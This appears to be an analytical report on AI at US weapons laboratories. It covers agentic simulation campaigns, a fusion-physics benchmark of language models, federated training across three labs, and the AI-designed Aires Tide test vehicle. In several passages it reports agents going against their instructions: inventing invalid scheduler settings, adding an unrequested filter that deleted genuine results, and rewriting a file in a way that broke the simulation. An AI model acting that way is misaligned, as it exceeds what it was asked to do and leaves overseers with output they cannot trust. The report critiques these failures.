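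Its conclusion has a similar problem. The agent named one capsule as the best overall, with an areal density of 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but the same five thicknesses appear in the final round with a value of 0.18. A trained surrogate should give the same output for the same input, so the agent probably misread the plot at least once. The other designs in that round score between 0.17 and 0.20, so an error of this size could easily change their order.

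### Three studies on Tuolumne

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version on Tuolumne, a smaller Livermore machine with 1,152 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). They added a geometry agent that builds the mesh, the grid of cells on which a code solves its equations. All three studies concern ripples on the boundary between two materials, which can grow into jets and ruin an implosion.

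In the first study, agents running on o3 tried to stop ripples from growing when a shock wave crosses from metal into plastic. They simulated 20 designs spread across the range and then 20 more near the best one. Their score fell from 4.1 to 3.7, an improvement of about 10%. The whole study took 40 minutes. Menon and colleagues estimate that an expert would need days to do the same, but they didn't time one.

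The second study, also with o3, used a surrogate the laboratory had trained on 1,024 MARBL simulations of one copper plate hitting another at two kilometres per second. The surrogate runs in about 10 milliseconds instead of 30 minutes, and its average error was under 5% on designs outside its training data. When asked to find the design with the smallest jet, the agents found the best possible one in all five attempts, within 40 evaluations. Many of 100 attempts with a standard optimisation method got stuck on worse designs. Some knowledge of physics makes this problem fairly easy, though, because a surface without ripples produces almost no jet.

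The agents' task was to find the design with the largest jet. They chose one that scored 277 and called it the "global champion", but the standard method found a design with a higher score. Menon and colleagues write that the largest jet should come from the pattern the agents chose, in which ripples alternate between the two extremes. If that is right, the higher score may be an error in the surrogate that the standard method happened to find. Menon and colleagues report full simulations that support the alternating pattern. A full simulation of the higher-scoring design would settle the matter, but they do not report one.

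In the third study, agents using GPT-5.4 managed 1,800 MARBL runs to find conditions in which a heavy fluid mixes as little as possible with a lighter one. The problem had ten variables, two of which set the pattern of the initial ripples. The two best designs from a first sweep of 200 runs had different ripple patterns, and the agents proposed refining each design and also swapping their patterns. One of the swaps gave the lowest mixing score, 0.0179, in 60 runs, compared with 0.0244 in the first sweep and 0.0202 in the largest refinement, which used 1,000 runs.

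Refining only the best design from the first sweep would have missed this. But the campaign ran only once, and nobody gave a standard optimiser the same 1,800 runs, so it is hard to know how much of the success was luck.

Early experiments without human supervision wasted computing time on badly planned runs. The team therefore made the agents wait for an expert's approval before each follow-up study. The agents made fewer mistakes when each tool did one narrow job and rejected impossible values.

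### What a surrogate saves and what it can miss

Suppose one full simulation takes 1,000 node-hours, where a node-hour is one node working for one hour, and a designer wants the best of a million candidates. The designer could run full simulations of them all, or train a surrogate on 500 full simulations, use it to score the million, and run full simulations of its top 50.

| | Simulate everything | Use a surrogate |
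|---|---|---|
| Full simulations | 1,000,000 | 500 + 50 |
| Node-hours | 1,000,000,000 | 550,000 |
| Time on the whole of Tuolumne | 99 years | 20 days |

A million surrogate predictions at 10 milliseconds each take less than three hours, so the surrogate's own compute time hardly matters. The second option needs about 1,800 times less compute, and that amount is realistic, since LLNL, the Livermore laboratory, lists a project that is using 700,000 node-hours to make programmers more productive.

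The final 50 simulations show the designer which shortlisted designs the surrogate overrated, but a design it underrated may never reach the shortlist to be checked. Suppose a candidate would score 102 in the full simulation, but the surrogate predicts 95 because few of the 500 training runs resembled it. If the lowest predicted score on the shortlist is 98, nobody simulates that candidate. The project still looks like a success, because the 50 full simulations agree well with the predictions and the best of them scores 100.

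The designer would do better to choose extra runs from regions where the training data is thin than to pick rejected designs at random. Running 50 random rejected designs would take another 50,000 node-hours, and if the surrogate badly underrates 1% of all designs, those runs would have only about a 40% chance of including one of those designs.

Sparsely sampled regions are common. If 500 runs are spread evenly over five thicknesses, they allow fewer than four values of each. With ten variables, as in the mixing study, covering every combination of just two values of each would take 1,024 runs. Errors in the corners can therefore be much larger than 5% even when the average is 5%. In fusion, the errors are probably largest near the point of ignition, where a small change in thickness can decide whether the fuel burns and where designers most want an accurate answer.

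### The October 2026 fusion assessment

An agent may run a code smoothly and still misunderstand the physics. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) at Los Alamos and NVIDIA tested that understanding by asking 22 language models 250 questions, three times each, without internet access. Two fusion researchers had checked every question and answer. The questions were split roughly equally among explanations, numerical calculations, derivations and finding the right equation for a situation.

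Software first checked numbers, units and algebra. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Ultra) then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. For a numerical question, the correct value was worth 55% of the marks, and the rest went to units, method and assumptions. If at least two judges found a critical physics error, the answer could score no more than 40%, even if the final number was right.

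Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra, also took the test, so they may have favoured answers that resembled their own. But all three judges agreed on the top three models. The researchers checked 30 judgements and agreed with every one, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several per cent.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 69.2 out of 100. Inkling Small, a model with public weights, scored 65.9, GPT-5.4 63.2 and Nemotron Ultra 58.3. Every model did worst on numerical calculations, where the judges found critical errors in 58% to 71% of answers, depending on the model. By subject, Sonnet 5 did worst on fusion concepts (55.0) and hydrodynamics (58.3), the study of moving fluids, which is central to weapons codes. These scores probably understate the ability of the models laboratories could buy in October 2026, since Anthropic had already released the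 more capable Claude Fable 5.

The researchers then trained a smaller open model, which they named Prospero, on about 1.3 million scientific documents and a million questions with worked answers. Prospero scored about 40, which was 10.7 points higher than the original model but still far below the leading models. It did worse than the original on 53 of the 250 questions. The training material was public, but a separate pilot has trained a model on the laboratories' own data.

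The other method, retrieval, lets the model search documents while it answers. This raised the score of a small model, Gemma 4, from 34.7 to about 49, but made no significant difference to GPT-5.4, which presumably knew most of the literature already. Even a frontier model would have large gaps in its knowledge of weapons, so access to secret documents might help it more than this result suggests.

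Radha and colleagues also set a problem in which a lighter fluid holds up a heavier one against strong acceleration. A ripple on the boundary starts one micrometre high and 100 micrometres long. It grows exponentially at first and reaches about 2.6 micrometres after one nanosecond. The exponential formula gives about 100 micrometres at 3.3 nanoseconds, but it no longer applies by then because large ripples grow at a steady speed. One of the methods in the paper gives about 33 micrometres instead.

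None of the four leading models calculated the later value correctly. Sonnet 5 and Inkling Small warned that the formula was no longer valid, while GPT-5.4 and Nemotron Ultra applied it anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, got the right answer only after the researchers gave it the main insight in the prompt, that the growth changes from exponential to steady.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on a longer task. The researchers gave it three references and asked when a fuel of hydrogen and boron could keep itself burning. It derived the conditions, wrote and ran a program, and calculated the fusion rate to within about 2.4% of the value it read from a published graph. It also converted the energies to the right frame of reference without a reminder and pointed out where the formulas in the references were too simple. It noted that its own calculation left out the exchange of energy between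 electrons and ions. The fusion scientists who read the result found it consistent with the assumptions, but so dense that it was hard to interpret.

### Livermore's agents for building and tuning programs

Before a simulation can run, someone has to build the program for a particular machine and find settings that make it run fast. In *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) gave this work to agents based on Google's Gemini models. The agents built, launched and tuned five well-known supercomputing programs on commercial cloud servers, with 21 types to choose from.

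The agents easily built LAMMPS, which simulates atoms. They couldn't build Laghos, the program in the Design Assistant's first study, within ten attempts, but they succeeded every time once the researchers told them which versions of its supporting software to use. When asked for the 2023 version of another program, AMG, the agents always built the 2013 version, whose results aren't comparable with the newer version's. This failure is more dangerous than a crash because the program still runs and returns a number.

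In tuning, the agents usually did best when they chose their own next step. On LAMMPS this was more than twice as fast as following formulas the researchers wrote. The formulas were a weak baseline, though, and for AMG one of them led to requests so large that runs ran out of memory or time. The researchers also thought the agents often stopped before finding the best settings.

In a follow-up, *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) had agents translate job scripts, the instructions that tell a supercomputer how to run a program, between two scheduling systems. All 982 translations into the first system passed its automatic check, but that check shows only that the system can read a script, not that the script does the right thing. The researchers then tested translations in the other direction by running them. Of 76 commands, 13 contained an invalid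 setting for assigning work to processors. In all 13 cases, the agent had noted that no equivalent setting existed, then invented one against its instructions.

The agents did best on a biology task, finding genetic variants in DNA data. In 21 attempts they produced 19 usable results, 18 of which matched an expert's exactly. In the other, the agent added a quality filter that nobody had requested, which removed 230 genuine variants. Sochat and Milroy suggest using a second agent or a checking program to catch such unrequested changes.

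According to LLNL, Menon's team at Livermore plans to go further, using agents to find the slow parts of a program, rewrite them for parallel processors and verify that the new version is correct.

### What built-in physics checks change

Stanford researchers Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi made this kind of checking central to their design in *Reliability by Architecture* (2026). They built agents around GEOS, an open-source code for underground fluid flow and rock movement, and tested them on carbon dioxide storage problems. Like a weapons code, GEOS combines several kinds of physics and needs an input file whose parts are all consistent.

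Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote input files for two problems, ten times each, in four versions of the system. A simulation was accepted only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

| Version of the system | Input files with valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| + ordinary code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
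| + ordinary code that calculates the starting conditions and well settings | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation, the model wrote files that GEOS could read, but the physics in them was still wrong. Acceptance rose only when the researchers moved the physical set-up from the model to ordinary code with fixed rules. The checks stopped the system from presenting bad simulations as successes, but didn't improve any simulation.

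One error shows why the system needs more than one kind of check. The request was to inject two kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for four years, then monitor the site. The model's files instead set the rate at five or ten kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. The simulation passed the physics check because the mass of gas underground matched the mass injected, and only a comparison with the original request revealed the mistake.

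In another test, the researchers planted seven faults and turned off the input checks. The solver or the later physics checks caught five but missed a negative rock density and a sealing layer that let fluid through as easily as the storage layer. The full system rejects the negative density before the run starts. The sealing layer fault is harder to catch because its value is possible for other rock, so the system has to compare each layer with the request.

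Repairs can also cause damage. During development, the model rewrote a whole file to remove some warnings and in doing so deleted the event that drove the simulation. GEOS then exited without calculating anything. The final system allows only small edits and checks that the rest of the file still works. It fixed three planted faults with one edit each and left unchanged two files that had no faults.

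The 20 out of 20 result is impressive, but the researchers had used the same two problems while developing the rules, and they chose faults that the system already had a way to repair. A weapons laboratory would have to write and test its own rules for each class of problem, which would take up the expert time that the agents are supposed to save.

The Design Assistant handles inputs similarly, with narrow tools that reject invalid values, but relies more on experts to judge whether a simulation makes sense. No expert can look closely at each of the 1,800 runs in a campaign, so automatic checks on the results would be useful.

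### Verification and validation

Verification tests whether a code solves its equations correctly. A code that passes can still fail validation, which tests whether those equations match what happens in an experiment.

As a verification test, Taverniers and colleagues ran GEOS on a textbook problem with an exact solution, in which water drains from a porous material under a load. With a fine mesh and short time steps, the largest errors were about 1%. Another of their tests shows why passing physics checks isn't enough. They made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off a feature that steadies the solver. The simulation finished, conserved mass and passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%.

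Validating a simulation code requires measurements. More computing with the early National Ignition Facility codes would not have corrected their wrong prediction of ignition. The full simulations in the invented example have the same weakness, because they check the surrogate's selections with the same code that generated its training data.

A language model's report on a simulation does not verify or validate the simulation. The model can correctly describe a Latin hypercube it never made, and it writes just as clearly when a number is wrong. When an agent draws a conclusion about a capsule, it reads a plot from a surrogate that imitates MARBL, which approximates nature, and errors can enter at each step. Agents can help by running the tests, for instance by repeating a simulation on finer and finer meshes until the answer stops changing, but the evidence is then the test results and not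 the agent's account of them.

Shachar and colleagues write that before their system could design real experiments, researchers would have to calibrate it against experimental data, estimate its uncertainty, correct for known differences between the code and reality, and compare its predictions with new measurements.

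## An engineering pilot: one model trained on three laboratories' data

In 2025, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore built a prototype language model trained on all three laboratories' documents. They used federated learning, in which sites train one model together by exchanging model weights, so no laboratory gave its documents to the others.

### Why train a model as well as run one

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads the project, blames the shortcomings of commercial models on the "inaccessibility" of the laboratories' data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's simulation programme, told Sandia's newspaper that the agency would need to train and "consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets. The laboratories would have to repeat the training for every newer model they adopt.

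According to Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, the project aims to shorten the modernisation of nuclear weapons, which takes more than a decade. A model trained on the old reports could save engineers a lot of searching and writing. But much of the decade or more goes into making and testing parts, which a language model can't do.

Retrieval from stored documents takes less computing than training and works well enough inside one laboratory, but a Sandia engineer can't use it to search reports that Los Alamos may not share. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives this limit as a reason to try federated training. The laboratories want to share the model without sharing the data.

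### How the sites train together

The team named the prototype Chandler, after a city in Arizona that is a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories. Each site starts with the same open-weight model, usually one from Meta's Llama family. It then continues the model's original training on its own documents, adjusting the weights so that the model better predicts the next piece of text. After a while the sites send their weights to be averaged, then resume training from the average.

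Each laboratory trains the model with Torchtitan, a free program from Meta. NVIDIA's NVFlare, whose server runs at Sandia, starts the rounds, collects the weights and returns the average. Each laboratory runs a small client program on a login node, the shared computer through which staff reach a supercomputer. The client connects to the server through an encrypted tunnel and submits the training job to the local queue.

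The sites could therefore keep their own hardware. Sandia and Los Alamos have machines with NVIDIA chips, while Livermore's El Capitan uses AMD chips. With the largest model on 16 nodes, each AMD chip processed about 638 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and each NVIDIA chip about 391. These speeds aren't a fair comparison of the chips because the team divided the work differently on the two machines.

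The laboratories also needed permission to exchange weights. Executives of the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme at the three sites agreed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and weight transfers. The laboratories do not appear to have published its text, so outsiders can't tell what checks weights must pass before they leave a site.

Carlson's team had the most trouble with the size of the models. Averaging them requires holding several copies in memory, and the login nodes have little to spare. Carlson puts one copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, but that figure fits 16-bit numbers, and a 32-bit copy would take about 280. Even at 130 gigabytes, each site would send and receive a total of about two terabytes over eight rounds. NVIDIA and other software developers helped to cut the memory use, and Carlson no longer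 considers it a bottleneck. Keeping the sites synchronised is still a problem. The server and clients sit idle most of the time but must stay in constant contact, and a lost connection can make the run fail.

### The averaging step

The standard way to combine the models is a weighted average, calculated separately for every parameter:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the value that site $k$ reached in its own training, $n_k$ is the number of documents at that site, and $n$ is the total number of documents at all sites. Suppose three sites have 100, 300 and 600 documents, and their values for one parameter are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The software repeats this for every other parameter, up to 70 billion, and every site continues training from the new values.

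A plain average would give 0.37, because the smallest site would count for a third of the result instead of a tenth. Weighting by size brings the merged model closer to what the sites would get by pooling their documents, but doesn't match it exactly because the sites' model weights drift apart between averages. Averaging more often reduces this drift but requires transferring the weights more often. In the runs that Carlson timed, the sites averaged eight times over two passes through the data.

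Neither Carlson nor Sandia's announcement specifies whether the pilot weighted by data size. Weighting by number of documents would have made little difference in those timed runs, because Sandia had 41,472 of the 124,459 documents, almost exactly a third. It could matter a lot for the laboratories' own documents, which Carlson describes as "not evenly balanced". Weighting by tokens could also give a different result, because one item in the timed runs was 40 million tokens long, about 2,500 times the average, and the site that held it would count for more than it would by documents.

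### Sizes, data and training times

Carlson's team trained Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters and later added NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. One of its two text collections contains about two billion tokens of public scientific papers from the arXiv website, all posted since January 2024 and therefore new to Llama, whose training data stops in December 2023. The team can legally gather these papers in one place, so it uses them as a stand-in for laboratory data to compare federated with ordinary training. The other collection is what Carlson calls "actual data from three labs", with about 150 million tokens from Sandia in the initial set. Meta trained its larger Llama 3 models on around 15 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many as the Sandia data.

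The team published training times for the public papers:

| Model | All the papers in one place | Sandia's third alone | Three sites, federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished in August 2026 |

The 70-billion-parameter run was quicker than the 8-billion run because it used 64 chips instead of four. If exchanging weights took no time, a federated run would take about as long as training on Sandia's third of the data alone. The federated run took 4 hours longer for the smallest model and 13 hours longer for the next smallest. Some of the extra time was spent in the machines' queues, and the rest probably went to moving weights and waiting for the slowest site.

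The timed federated runs used Hops and El Dorado at Sandia and RZAdams at Livermore. No Los Alamos machine is named, so a Sandia machine may have stood in for Los Alamos in these runs, although Los Alamos did take part in the prototype. El Dorado is a smaller system with El Capitan's architecture, and staff use it to prepare their codes for El Capitan, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world* (2024).

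### Whether the prototype used secret data

None of the laboratories has said whether any of the training data was classified, but the evidence points to unclassified internal documents. A talk abstract by Carlson and Chris Siefert, published by NVIDIA (2025), calls the data "internal scientific documents", and Carlson's slides call it "proprietary". Hammond described training on classified datasets as a future need for NNSA. The machines also fit this reading, since Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* places RZAdams on the unclassified network and Sandia National Laboratories lists Hops on its restricted network, which is separate from its classified one.

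The contrary evidence comes from NVIDIA, which supplied the software. Its *Industry Use Cases* describes training across three "classified systems" and adds that the prototype ran on El Capitan, which sits in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility. But Sandia's announcement mentions El Capitan only for a test of how Torchtitan's speed scales with the number of nodes, which needs no secret documents. A machine on a classified network also couldn't have swapped weights with Hops. NVIDIA probably conflated the two pieces of work. The laboratories may have done a separate, unannounced classified run, but nothing public shows that they did.

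So the pilot has probably not yet included the hardest part of what Hammond wants, moving weights between sites after training them on Restricted Data.

### What the weights can give away

At an exhibition in Washington in May 2026, Sandia presented federated language models that "keep NNSA data secure" (Sandia Lab News, *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo*, 2026). This is true of the documents, which stay at the laboratory that owns them. The three laboratories don't have to combine their collections in one central store, which would be an attractive target for spies, and any of them can leave before the next training round.

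The weights are less private. A model gets better at predicting a text by storing something about it, and researchers have repeatedly recovered whole passages of training text from language models by giving them the right prompts. Passages that occur many times in the training data are the easiest to recover. Someone who holds the weights can make as many attempts as they like, with no filter to block them or log to record them.

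A research summary from the Department of Energy (2026) reports that the updates exchanged in federated learning can also leak sensitive information. The related paper is about membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data. A spy could use this to confirm that a leaked report is genuine.

Averaging only partly hides each site's contribution. In the example above, the middle site knows the new value (0.44), its own value (0.4) and its share (30%). It can subtract its own contribution of 0.12 and divide the remaining 0.32 by 0.7 to get 0.457, the weighted average of the other two. With only two sites, the same subtraction would give the other site's weights exactly. Whoever does the averaging learns more, because they receive each site's weights separately. The team began with swarm learning, in which the sites take turns at random to do the averaging,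 but large models needed too much memory for this, so Sandia's server now receives every site's weights for those models.

The usual defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can change the weights and then adds random noise. Accuracy stayed stable with such noise in an Oak Ridge study of federated fine-tuning on a supercomputer, according to the Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems* (2026). Carlson doesn't list differential privacy among the pilot's methods. It would also suit weapons data less well than medical records, where a patient's details may appear in only one record. A fact about a warhead may appear in hundreds of reports, and noise that hides any one report won't hide a fact they all repeat.

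Sandia plans more research to ensure that the model "will not memorize or replicate the shared data but still understand it". That goal is sensible for most confidential documents, but Restricted Data covers information however it is worded. A user who gets a secret design fact in paraphrase has still learned it. The case for treating the model's weights as secret therefore grows stronger as the model understands secret documents better.

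The Department of Energy does not appear to have published a rule on how to classify weights trained on Restricted Data. The cautious choice would be to give them the same classification as the most sensitive document in the training set. The laboratories could then exchange them only over classified networks and run the model only on classified machines. "Need to know", the principle that even people with clearances see only the secrets their work requires, would also be hard to enforce, because staff can't easily restrict access to the part of a model that came from a particular document. Anyone allowed to question the merged model might learn information from all three laboratories.

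If the weights are as secret as the documents, there is much less reason to treat them differently. NNSA's new classified cloud could make it practical to pool the documents, if the laboratories agreed to share them. Federated training would still let each site keep control of its files and use the computers it already has.

### Whether the merged model is better

The pilot showed that three laboratories with different chips and job queues can train one model together. Nobody has published a score for the resulting model, Chandler, so there is no public evidence that it answers questions better than the Llama model it started from.

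The team could probably produce some of this evidence already, since the timing table implies it has trained the 1-billion and 8-billion models in all three ways. A fair test would put the same unseen questions to the original model, a model trained by one laboratory alone, the federated model and a model trained on pooled data. The federated model should beat the first two and come close to the pooled one. If it can't beat a laboratory's own model, the laboratories gain little by cooperating. Carlson reports that reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers, improved performance but took far more resources to train, and gives no figures.

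Federated training has worked well in other projects. *Photon* (2025) reports training language models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch that predicted text better than models trained in one place. Five drug companies jointly fine-tuned OpenFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, on their private data in under ten weeks. The merged model did better than the public version and than any single company's, according to a talk abstract from NVIDIA. Both results come from the people who built the systems, and neither involves answering questions about internal reports.

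Laboratories can also run frontier models instead of Chandler, without any training. In the fusion assessment by Los Alamos and NVIDIA, a small model remained far behind the leading ones even after extra training on scientific documents. The pilot's Llama models date from 2024, and a newer model with the right report in its prompt may well do better on questions that one laboratory's files can answer. Chandler has the best chance of doing better on questions whose answers are in another laboratory's files. The team could test those questions and publish the scores without revealing the questions themselves.

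Carlson's group is now adapting the same set-up for the Genesis Mission, to train large models that predict the solutions of physics equations. These models' quality should be easier to measure, because researchers can compare each prediction with a conventional simulation.

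## A case report: the Aires Tide flight test vehicle

Aires Tide is an 11-foot cone that the weapons laboratories designed with the help of a commercial frontier model and then printed in metal. It is meant to fly through the atmosphere and measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon undergoes on the way to its target. NNSA (2026) announced it on 24 June 2026, and it went on display on the National Mall in Washington the next day. It is the most detailed public example of a frontier model being used in stockpile work, although nearly all the detail comes from NNSA and the people who built the vehicle.

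### What the vehicle is for

Flight testing is the last step in developing a weapon, as Williams explains in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). The laboratories and the military launch close copies of the weapon, without the fissile material, from missiles or aircraft. Each test vehicle costs about $1 million to $2 million, and the laboratories have to fit their tests into the armed services' crowded schedule. A cheap vehicle of their own would let the laboratories fly components more often.

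According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, this vehicle is a concept demonstrator and will not go into production. Williams is more interested in the method as a way to develop new weapons quickly, and acknowledges that this raises questions about an arms race.

### From specification to metal

Laboratory engineers gave the model specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and it generated thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design over many rounds. People made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

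Daniel Turner, who leads the project at Sandia, described the middle steps in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The team connected the AI to its simulation tools so it could start runs, compare the results and offer the engineer several options. Turner's example was a structure that holds the payload in place without heating up during flight. All the modelling of heat flow and vibration ran on El Capitan. The AI worked as an agent, much like Livermore's Design Assistant for fusion capsules. The process is also a version of the loop that CSIS describes, though nobody on the project has said that the results were used to update the model's weights.

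Williams calls the machine the "principal designer". Sandia describes a narrower role, in which AI tools designed the internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and power connections, and helped the vehicle withstand heat and stress. Sandia doesn't credit AI with designing the outer cone, which may have been part of the specification.

NNSA and Sandia did not name the model in their announcements. Williams says only that it is a commercial frontier model, with guardrails configured for national security work, and that an industry team spent "the better part of a year" loading it onto Venado. OpenAI's o3 launched at Los Alamos seven months after the company's agreement with the lab, which fits that account. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the team's tools, presumably meaning o3. The same list includes an AI computer called "ANATO", which looks like a mishearing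 of Venado. The model was very probably o3, but the only direct evidence is a trade magazine's account of an interview. If it was o3, a current model may be able to contribute more than this project suggests.

Neither announcement mentions a surrogate model, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory may have used one, since its *AI at LLNL* lists "AI-enabled payload optimization" as part of its contribution. If so, some of the AI behind this "AI-designed" vehicle would be of a kind the laboratories used long before they had o3.

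The Kansas City National Security Campus, the NNSA plant that makes non-nuclear parts for weapons, printed the fuselage at its satellite site in Albuquerque. The printer spreads a thin layer of powdered Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel and chromium, and eight lasers fuse the powder into solid metal before the next layer goes on. The team divided the conical fuselage into seven sections and printed them nested one inside another. The print was 18 inches high, needed about a seventh of the layers of a full-height cone, and took less than six days. The team had already printed a carbon fibre prototype in January 2026, along with several smaller versions.

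Turner found it hardest to get the sites to communicate and share design files. NNSA's classified cloud, which the agency announced six days after Aires Tide, is supposed to make this easier.

The project provides less evidence about co-location. Williams stresses that the model ran on air-gapped classified computers, but NNSA was willing to show the finished vehicle to tourists, so its outer structure can't contain many secrets. The engineers could perhaps have done much of the work with a model in an ordinary cloud, unless the payload specifications were classified.

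### What flew in Utah

In May 2026 the team dropped two small versions of Aires Tide from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Sandia reports that one of the drops, on 19 May, used a half-scale vehicle. Flight controls kept the vehicles stable, and sensors recorded shock and vibration. The team recovered one vehicle for further study.

NNSA called both flights successful and wrote that its scientists had dropped "the vehicle", which could lead readers to think the 11-foot version flew. Neither NNSA nor Sandia has reported a flight of the full-size vehicle.

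The drops were also far gentler than the flight of a real weapon. Even without air resistance, an object falling from 32,000 feet would hit the ground at about 440 metres per second, a little above the speed of sound. A warhead from an intercontinental missile enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second, so each kilogram has about 250 times as much energy to lose, much of it as heat. The drops therefore couldn't test the vehicle's resistance to heat, which was one of the main things the team used AI and El Capitan to improve.

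The vibration data is also hard to transfer, because a half-size copy in the same material naturally vibrates at twice the frequency of the original. Turner calls the measurements baseline data for later designs, which seems fair. They can show that the vehicle is stable and that its instruments work.

Sandia National Laboratories can get closer to real conditions with a sounding rocket, a small research rocket that carries instruments up and lets them fall back. It used one for the W93, the first new US nuclear weapon in development in more than 30 years. The flight gave engineers real re-entry vibration data for their models, according to Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system*. A similar flight would be a much better test of Aires Tide.

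### One-fifteenth of the cost, one-seventh of the time

NNSA says that Aires Tide was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". It doesn't say which vehicle it used for comparison or which costs it counted. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratories have data for such comparisons, but gave no figures.

The claim that the project was seven times faster than usual doesn't match Sandia's account. Sandia says the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. That makes the project about 4.8 times faster. To be seven times faster, the team would have needed to finish in about three and a half months, or the usual process would have to take nearly three years. Counting until the drop on 19 May, the project took around seven months, which is a little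 over three times faster.

NNSA may have meant only the time it takes to manufacture a vehicle. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said that the laboratories are "producing these vehicles in weeks", which also sounds like making another copy of a finished design. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* repeated both ratios and said they stood out most in the announcement, but they are hard to interpret without a baseline.

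The cost baseline is probably the $1 million to $2 million that Williams gives for a test vehicle. One-fifteenth of that is about $67,000 to $133,000. Williams estimates the saving at "perhaps" tenfold per flight test, which would mean a cost of $100,000 to $200,000 if the two figures cover the same costs.

Either amount is too small to include the design work. Ten engineers on salaries of $120,000 would cost $500,000 over five months, before overheads or time on two of the country's largest supercomputers. The saving therefore almost certainly applies to building one more vehicle from a finished design. Even then, the comparison may overstate the saving, because the vehicles that cost $1 million to $2 million closely copy a weapon and are carried by military missiles and aircraft, while Aires Tide has flown only as a small version under a balloon.

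NNSA also gives Genesis too much credit by calling Aires Tide the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Work on the vehicle began in October 2025, before Trump signed the order creating the mission on 24 November, and Venado and El Capitan were already running by then.

### Printing's share and the model's share

If the cost figure covers only making one more copy, most of the saving must come from printing. Printing wastes much less metal than cutting parts from larger blocks, because it uses almost all of its powder, and a printer can make all seven sections at once. The model could have reduced that cost only by finding a shape that needs less metal or is easier to print, and nobody has reported that it did.

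The time saving is harder to divide because Sandia has not published a breakdown of the usual two years. The table shows how much design and testing would have to speed up for the whole project to take five months if printing and assembly take one month.

| Time usually spent making the vehicle | Total with printing but no other change | Required change in design and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 24 months | 19 months | from 18 months to 4 |
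| 12 of 24 months | 13 months | from 12 months to 4 |
| 18 of 24 months | 7 months | from 6 months to 4 |

Printing accounts for nearly all of the speedup in the last row. In the first row, design and testing had to become more than four times faster, and the model might account for much of that gain.

o3 wouldn't deserve all the credit for the project's speed. A demonstrator that will never carry a weapon can skip much of the qualification work that slows an ordinary programme, and a project with the attention of NNSA's administrator probably doesn't wait long for time on El Capitan. The physics simulations weren't new either. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Streamlined Flight Performance* (2023) described a code called Sora that simulates a vehicle, its warhead and its flight together, including air chemistry at hypersonic speed, heat flow and the effect of clouds. NNSA did not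 say in its announcement which code El Capitan ran for Aires Tide, but Livermore clearly had suitable tools before o3 existed.

The model's most plausible contribution is setting up simulations. Turner says that engineers could otherwise spend "99%" of their time on this. That is surely a figure of speech, and the true share limits how much the model can speed up design. If set-up takes half of the design time and the model does all of it, design becomes twice as fast. A fivefold speed-up would require set-up to take 80% of the time. The laboratories could work out the true share from their own timesheets.

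### Plutonium, explosives, archives and experiments

Reports of other stockpile uses are much less detailed, and most describe plans. The published record for these uses does not support Vox's claim that AI tools are "already revolutionizing" research at Los Alamos.

When Los Alamos National Laboratory launched o3 in August 2025, it wrote that Venado "will be used" to study how plutonium ages. It didn't say what kind of AI it had in mind, and it has announced no result. A language model could help staff search old reports and write input files. For the physics, a surrogate model of the forces between atoms would probably matter more, because ageing begins with damage at that scale. Perez's team trained surrogates of this kind on Venado for fusion reactor walls. A measured result might be a new estimate of how long the plutonium cores will last, checked against old metal from the stockpile.

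Similar methods have an obvious use in the search for less reactive explosives, which are harder to set off by accident in a fire or a crash. Chemists can think of far more molecules than they can safely make, and a surrogate model could rank the candidates before any are made. But this is only a possibility without a published project. Los Alamos didn't mention explosives when it launched o3, and Scientific American doesn't include them among the weapons challenges it describes.

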